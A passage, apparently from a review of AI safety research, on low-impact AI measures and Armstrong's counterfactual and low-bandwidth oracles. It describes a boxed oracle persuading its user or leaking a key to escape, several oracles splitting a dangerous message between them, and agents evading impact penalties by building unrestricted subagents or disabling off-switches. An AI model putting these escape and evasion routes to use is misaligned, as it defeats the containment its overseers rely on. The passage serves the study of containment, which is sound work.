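### Letting useful effects back in

Since harmful effects are hard to list in advance but the desired effect usually isn't, Armstrong and Levinstein looked for ways to exempt the desired one. The simplest is to exempt the AI's message, O, by comparing worlds in which the same message appears:

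R = max |P(V|X, O) − P(V|¬X, O)|

If the AI stays off, a random device such as a noisy gas types the message instead. The device will almost never produce anything coherent, but the AI only needs to consider what would follow if it did. In 2013, Armstrong used the example of an AI that supplies the coordinates for a laser to destroy a comet and then turns itself off. Daniel Dewey pointed out that if a sensible message appeared after the activation signal had failed, the most likely explanation would be that something else, such as a cosmic ray, had switched on the AI. Armstrong therefore specified that in the comparison world the message must come from the gas. This setup blocks every other route to influence, but the message itself can be as dangerous as before.

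Another method exempts the AI's success from the low-impact requirement. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI stays off. A year later, if the chosen stock has beaten all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The AI must keep the world similar to one in which a random pick won and the owners made the same announcement. That would happen one time in a thousand anyway, so the comparison world is an ordinary one, and the AI can make a lucky outcome likely without making the world strange. The method is limited to results that people could have reached by luck, because if success is almost impossible without the AI, the comparison world may be very odd, and resembling it doesn't guarantee safety.

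The most elaborate proposal uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid and deflect it. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. A form of utility indifference makes each act as if the other were off. Alice expects the laser to miss for lack of a y-coordinate, and so expects her answer to have little impact. Bob reasons the same way about his. Together, their answers let the laser hit the asteroid and save the Earth, but neither AI would have had a reason to slip anything dangerous into its coordinate.

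This works only while the two AIs can't observe each other. If they were robots and met, each would have to explain away the evidence that the other was running, and their behaviour would become unpredictable. In reply to Armstrong's announcement, Vanessa Kosoy objected that if people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, an AI that only does mathematics can find the coordinates. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, she argued, "the correct x-coordinate" might include some unintended way of influencing the world.

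Armstrong and Levinstein also wondered whether an AI could learn a general idea of low impact while assuming that the other AI was off, then apply it everywhere. But "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" also counts as low impact under that assumption. People can see that this rule is unnatural, but Armstrong and Levinstein knew of no easy way to make a machine reject it.

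Armstrong and Levinstein listed further weaknesses. An AI might find a loophole that nobody had thought of. It calculates the penalty R from its own probability estimates, so a careless definition might let it lower the penalty by changing how it makes them. Because R depends on these estimates, the AI's overall goal U is not a true utility function, and an agent with such a goal tends to change it. Many low-impact AIs could also have a large effect together. Making each indifferent to the others would fix this, but they cautioned that such patching stops when people run out of objections, which may be before the design is safe.

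### Sushi, vases and boxes

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated the problem with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster. They credited Armstrong's 2012 post with an informal version of the problem. They proposed experiments and pointed out faults in the obvious baselines for measuring impact. A robot that compares the world with its starting state will resist every change, including those that people make. Standing still is also a poor baseline for a robot carrying a heavy box, because stopping suddenly could be dangerous. They also suggested learning a penalty for side effects from many tasks, since painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture.

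In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind tested such choices of baseline. They credited Armstrong and Levinstein with the baseline in which the AI never runs, and used a version in which it runs but does nothing. They also tried a *stepwise* baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues had introduced. This baseline is what would have happened if the AI had skipped only its latest action.

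The *relative reachability* penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world. If an action puts 20 of 100 states permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.2. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so the penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

They ran three main tests on small grids. In the sushi test, a diner is about to eat a dish on a conveyor belt, and the agent should leave it alone. In the vase test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, where it would break. In the box test, it should avoid pushing a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. These are the results for the version of relative reachability that also counts delays:

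| Test | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Passes | Puts the vase back | Passes |
| Box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The vase result exposes a fault in the baseline that Armstrong favoured. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to restore the baseline. A medical AI with the same fault might cure a patient and then make sure that the patient died when the disease would have killed them.

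The stepwise baseline avoids this but fails to penalize some side effects. If a car would crash whenever its driver did nothing, an AI driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The experiments also relied on a perfect simulator and on comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside very small environments.

Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which measures impact using goals instead of states. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. It counts gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from gathering power but may also lead it to avoid improvements that people want. The method passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. In a further test with the inaction baseline,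 Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalised only for losses disabled their off-switch, while agents penalised for any change did not.

Later papers on avoiding side effects cite the low-impact paper. They include *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which proposes rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021).

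### Subagents and the return of human values

Armstrong found a serious problem with the newer measures. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), he described a robot whose goal is to press a blue button and which is penalised if its ability to reach a red one changes. It builds a second robot, programs it to wait two turns and then act without restriction, and switches it on. The first robot can still reach the red button as quickly as before, so it incurs no penalty. From then on the first robot does nothing, which the stepwise baseline never penalises, while the second is free to do anything.

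Under the inaction baseline, the second robot faces some limits, but the first can still use it to gain power. The loophole exists because the penalty measures what the agent itself could do. Armstrong concluded that the loophole does more damage to attainable utility preservation, which is meant to limit power, than to relative reachability, which is meant to preserve options. Twenty billion questions still works under the inaction baseline because it measures changes to the world, whichever robot makes them. But the agent puts the vase back under that baseline, so each baseline avoids a fault that the other has.

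Some researchers doubted the whole approach. According to *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Oliver Habryka, explaining a grant that supported Turner, thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the central problems of alignment. Turner disagreed with critics who thought simple measures would fail in complex settings, and said there was already evidence against this.

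Naiff and Goel, whose review draws heavily on Armstrong and Levinstein, question whether a low-impact approach can work without using human values at all. They repeat an argument Armstrong made in 2021. Suppose an AI has slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that in a billion years the planets will follow different orbits. Killing everybody would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. An AI needs some account of what people care about to rank the killing as the larger impact.

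They still think impact may be easier to learn than values. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act but disagreed about whether it was bad. An AI could also be cautious by treating an act as high-impact if any person would. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate model on people's ratings of impact. They did not test this, and they warned that an AI might learn to exploit the model's mistakes. The AI might also distort its picture of the world until its actions appeared harmless, and they found little research on this problem.

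Nayebi's 2025 design for a corrigible agent treats low impact as one safeguard among several.

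## The counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles of 2017

Even an oracle in a perfect box can change the world through the people who read its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) proposes two designs to deal with this. A *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of answers. Xavier O'Rorke co-wrote the 2018 version, titled *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.

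### Assuming the worst

An oracle that scores points for accuracy has a reason to make events easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that people ask to predict the stock market. If it forecasts a crash, investors may sell and cause the crash. That would be a *self-confirming prediction*, one that comes true because people hear it.

Nobody knows how persuasive a very capable oracle could be, so Armstrong assumed the worst. In his model, the oracle can be arbitrarily intelligent and the box is perfect, but some argument would convince its user, Alice, to let it out. The oracle gets the highest possible reward if it escapes.

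He then restated the problem in terms of cryptography. The oracle has a secret key instead of an argument, and it wins if the key reaches an eavesdropper called Eve, who sees everything that Alice sees. The persuasion in an answer is hard to measure, but a key has a definite length, even though Alice doesn't know it, so she can ask how much information the oracle can get past her.

Both designs depend on the model's assumption that the oracle tries to maximize only its reward in the current *episode*, which covers one question and its answer. This assumption makes Alice's task easier.

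### How the counterfactual oracle works

The design uses utility indifference to make the oracle answer as if nobody will read what it writes. One episode goes like this:

1. Alice chooses a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle outputs a number o, its prediction of F.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which it rarely does.
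4. If the device leaves the answer alone, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then does Alice read the answer.
5. If the device erases the answer, nobody sees it. An automatic system stores it inside the box, waits until F is known, and gives the oracle its score. The episode then ends.

An answer that persuaded Alice to open the box would earn the oracle nothing, because its reward is already fixed at zero when she reads it. The oracle must not be able to tell in advance what the device will do, because if it knew that Alice would read its answer, every answer would earn zero and it would have no reason to give the true one.

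The score in step 5 comes from a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the highest expected score to an honest prediction of the average. A common one is minus the squared error:

S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

Suppose a company is equally likely to make a profit of 0 or 10. A prediction of 5 scores −25 either way. A prediction of 10 scores −100 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages −50. In general, when the prediction has no effect on F:

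E[S(F, o)] = −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)²

Var(F) is the variance of F, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The oracle can't change that term, so it does best by answering o = E(F), which makes the other term zero. Some sensible-looking scores don't make the expected value the best answer. For example, if a company has a 60% chance of making 0 and a 40% chance of making 10, its expected profit is 4, but an oracle that loses one point for each unit of error does best by answering 0.

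A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent manipulation by itself. If people read the answer and react to it, F depends on o, and the oracle can raise its score by choosing an answer that lowers the variance. Armstrong's solution was to multiply the score by I_E, which equals 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 if it doesn't:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

E(R) = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − P(E)) × 0

The oracle can't affect P(E), because a random device determines it. It also can't affect F after an erasure, because nobody has seen the answer. It therefore does best by answering E(F|E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward but doesn't change the best answer.

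### Questions that fit, and the danger of asking twice

F can also stand for an event, with a value of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the event's probability. Alice can ask several questions at once by adding up their scores, and the answers can be any length. But she has to define F completely, because a machine must measure it after an erasure. Armstrong thought people could supply some of the measurements, but only if they were disciplined enough to measure dispassionately without having seen the prediction.

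After an erasure, Alice will be tempted to ask again or to try a second oracle. If she does, somebody reads a prediction in the cases where the first oracle is rewarded. The first oracle's best answer is then a forecast of a world that the second oracle has influenced, so a prediction can again affect the outcome, which the erasure was meant to prevent. What Alice does after an erasure therefore determines what the first oracle tells her when there is no erasure. She has to wait until F is known and the oracle has been scored before asking again, which takes a year if F is next year's profit.

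### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong tested the design on 26 fictional companies, one for each letter of the alphabet. A small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, learned to predict the profit of a company chosen at random. If the device erased the prediction, the company made its original profit. If not, the prediction changed the result:

published profit = 0.7 × original profit + 0.6 × prediction

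The network learned only from erased predictions. At first, its published predictions had the smaller error, because they partly came true. Training then reduced the error on erased predictions, but the error on published ones never fell below a certain level.

In Armstrong's example, a company that would have made 6 makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. He wrote that a published prediction could never be correct unless the profit was zero. But his formula does allow a self-confirming prediction p:

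p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, so p = 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5

If the oracle announces 10.5, the company makes 10.5. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have a reason to look for such self-fulfilling numbers.

The paper doesn't work out how large the published error should be after perfect training, but it gives enough information to do so. The companies' expected profits run from 23 down to −2 in steps of 1, and random variation with a variance of 1 comes on top. Say that the oracle has learned a company's expected profit m exactly, and the original profit turns out to be m + z. The published error is then:

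0.7(m + z) + 0.6m − m = 0.3m + 0.7z

The average of m² over the 26 companies is 166.5, so the average squared error is 0.09 × 166.5 + 0.49, or about 15.5. For erased predictions the average is 1, all from the random variation.

The experiment confirms that the network learns what the formula predicts. It doesn't test safety, because a network this small can't plan or persuade anybody.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

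The 2012 survey had already recommended limiting how much an oracle can say. In the 2017 design, Alice gives the oracle a list of permitted answers that is far too short to convey the key. One answer chosen from a list of 32 carries five bits, so an oracle that needs six bits to get out can't do it with one answer. Armstrong admitted that nobody knows what length is safe. A few bits might be enough to escape a badly built box, while an oracle that had to convince a large group of sceptics, each with a veto, might need an enormous message.

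The oracle can only choose from a short list, but Alice can ask it vaguer questions. Because she reads the answer and decides on the reward herself, she can ask for things she would recognise but couldn't define. Suppose she has a list of a thousand research projects and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. She funds the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and rewards the oracle if she later judges that its choice did better.

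These answers can still be self-fulfilling because people read them. In a second version of the company experiment, the oracle picked the most profitable company from a list of 14. Being picked raised a company's profit by 10 if it was in an even position (counting A as 0) and lowered it by 10 if it was in an odd one. Suppose the two strongest companies are B and E, with expected profits of 22 and 19. If the oracle picks B, B's profit falls to 12, below E's, and the oracle is wrong. If it picks E, E's profit rises to 29 and the oracle is right. Armstrong therefore recommended questions where the answer that would be best unannounced is still best once announced.

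Using several oracles to get round the length limit creates another danger. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits, and Alice asks each of two five-bit oracles for half of it. If she needs both halves before she can act on the answer and reward either oracle, each can deliver half of a dangerous message instead. They don't have to communicate to do this, because the first oracle can predict that the second will finish the message if only a few bits are missing.

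Armstrong's remedy was to split the question into parts that Alice can check one at a time. In his example, she is looking for a prize behind one of a hundred doors. If ten doors each lead to ten more, she can ask which of the first ten to open, go through it, find a sign that she is on the right track, and reward the oracle. The oracle's episode ends before anyone asks about the second set of doors. Many valuable questions can't be split like this. The design of a new drug, for instance, may give no sign of being right until it is complete.

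Armstrong later compared the designs in a simulation. The oracle had to predict a number that depended on its own prediction, and he hid an exploit near 2.5 that gave a perfect score. The exploit represented hacking the set-up or tricking a person. An oracle with 101 possible answers found it and used it from then on. An oracle limited to the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5 missed it because it lay between two of them. Armstrong put it there because he expected such exploits to be rare, and the safety of a short list of answers depends on that expectation being correct. The counterfactual oracle learned from the one turn in ten when a fixed value replaced its answer, and it settled on the correct average for those turns.

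### Objections and replies

The counterfactual oracle needs real erasures. If no answer is ever erased, every answer gets zero reward and the oracle has no incentive to be accurate. If one answer in a thousand is erased, 10,000 questions produce only about ten accuracy scores to learn from. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but destroy more answers. An owner with an urgent question will also want to recover an erased answer from the machine's memory.

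After the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed rewards at all, Armstrong (2019) made it less dependent on them in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*. An ordinary sequence predictor, trained to guess the next observation from past ones, can do the same job. Its history includes a mark wherever an erasure took place, and it always predicts the next observation as if that mark had just appeared. Its operators can also ask for a prediction without the mark and compare the two. A large difference suggests that the answer would change events.

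A more basic complaint is that the oracle describes the wrong world, one where nobody reads its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that anyone who reads the answer already knows this assumption is false. In the company experiment, an investor who reads "6" will see a profit of 7.8.

For some questions, though, people want to know what would happen if no one read the answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that when we ask about future risks, we hope that acting on the answers will make them wrong. If an oracle gives a dam a 30% chance of failing and engineers then repair it, the forecast has served its purpose. The objection is stronger for investors and others who have to plan around other people's reactions.

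The automatic scorer is another weak point, because it reads the answer even when nobody else does. It can safely subtract one number from another, but a program that grades long written answers is much more vulnerable, since the oracle would gain from any text that made the program award too many points. Restricting the oracle to numerical answers removes most of this risk, but it also rules out many of the questions people would most like to ask. The source that supplies F also has to be reliable.

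Small answers can also add up over many episodes. Ord's reset has the same weakness if an oracle cares about its later copies. The oracle in Armstrong's model cares only about its current episode, but a real system might also care about later ones.

The issue came up in a $1,000 contest that Armstrong ran in 2019 for good questions to ask his oracles. Armstrong reminded entrants that every question needed an automated way to check the answer. In the discussion of one entry, Christiano argued that people should look at which systems training would select, because it is more speculative to go by what a reward appears to encourage. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, Armstrong awarded him $50 for his critique. I think Christiano was right about where the difficulty is. The formula shows that manipulation earns no reward, but during training a system might come to care about later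 episodes without losing any reward for it.

The contest also produced the best use yet suggested for a counterfactual oracle. Wei Dai won $350 for ideas that included having the oracle predict what people would produce if they did a difficult piece of work themselves. When its answer is erased, they do the work, and the system compares their result with the prediction. Otherwise, they use the prediction instead of doing the work. This largely avoids Heitzig's objection, because a good essay, for example, is just as useful to people who didn't have to write it.

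### Later work on predictions that change events

Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed the counterfactual oracle with diagrams that show which variables an AI has an incentive to influence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) treats the oracle as a system that alternates between two modes. In one mode people read the answer but the reward is always zero, and in the other the oracle can earn a reward but nobody reads the answer, so it never has the ability and the incentive to influence the world at the same time. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the actual world beside the world in which nobody reads the answer, and no path leads from the actual world to the reward. Both papers cite Armstrong.

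Holtman, who also cites Armstrong, made the erasures part of the oracle's planning only. People always see the answer, but the oracle chooses it using a model of the world in which they see a blank screen. This loses no answers, but the learning system never observes how people behave after a blank screen. Holtman suggested using records of times when people had read answers to unrelated questions, which would have told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. He described Armstrong's real erasures as a form of exploration, in which a system tries something to learn what happens.

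Research on *performative prediction*, meaning predictions that influence what they predict, has produced an alternative that needs no hidden answers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the example of a Covid-19 forecast. In this example, officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one to many, so no single forecast can be right. The forecaster can instead predict many cases without distancing and few with it, which is correct whatever officials do. Unlike Armstrong's oracle, this forecaster gives people a forecast for the world they end up in. However, the forecaster must know every important way people might react, and events will test only one of the two forecasts.

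The most ambitious successor is the *Scientist AI*, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that predicts without goals. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the 2017 oracle paper for the point that even an AI that only answers questions affects the world through its users. It adds that several predictions may each come true if announced, which would let the AI choose among them.

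Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, want training to give no signal about what a prediction leads to, a property they call *consequence invariance*. In training, they would ask the system, for each of several possible answers, how likely an event would be if it gave that answer. They say the approach draws on earlier work on oracles. Their questions assume that someone reads the answer, whereas Armstrong's assumes that no one does. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

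Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite the 2012 survey as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They would instead train the AI inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their work resembles Armstrong's counterfactual design, but the inspiration they name is a 2017 paper on containment by Babcock and colleagues. They prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

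P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but don't measure either, so the theorem shows what has to be true for the system to be safe. The theorem doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

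When several answers would each come true, separate software around their predictor chooses one using written rules that people can audit. Heitzig, who cites the 2017 oracle paper, wants to remove the need to choose. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would all be self-confirming. His oracle reports a range instead. Under certain conditions, one end of the range is the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, and the other is the self-confirming value she would reach by asking repeatedly. If those are 40% and 10%, the oracle reports "10% to 40%". The 40% is close to what Armstrong's oracle would have told her, and the rest of the range shows how far the answer could move her chance of success.
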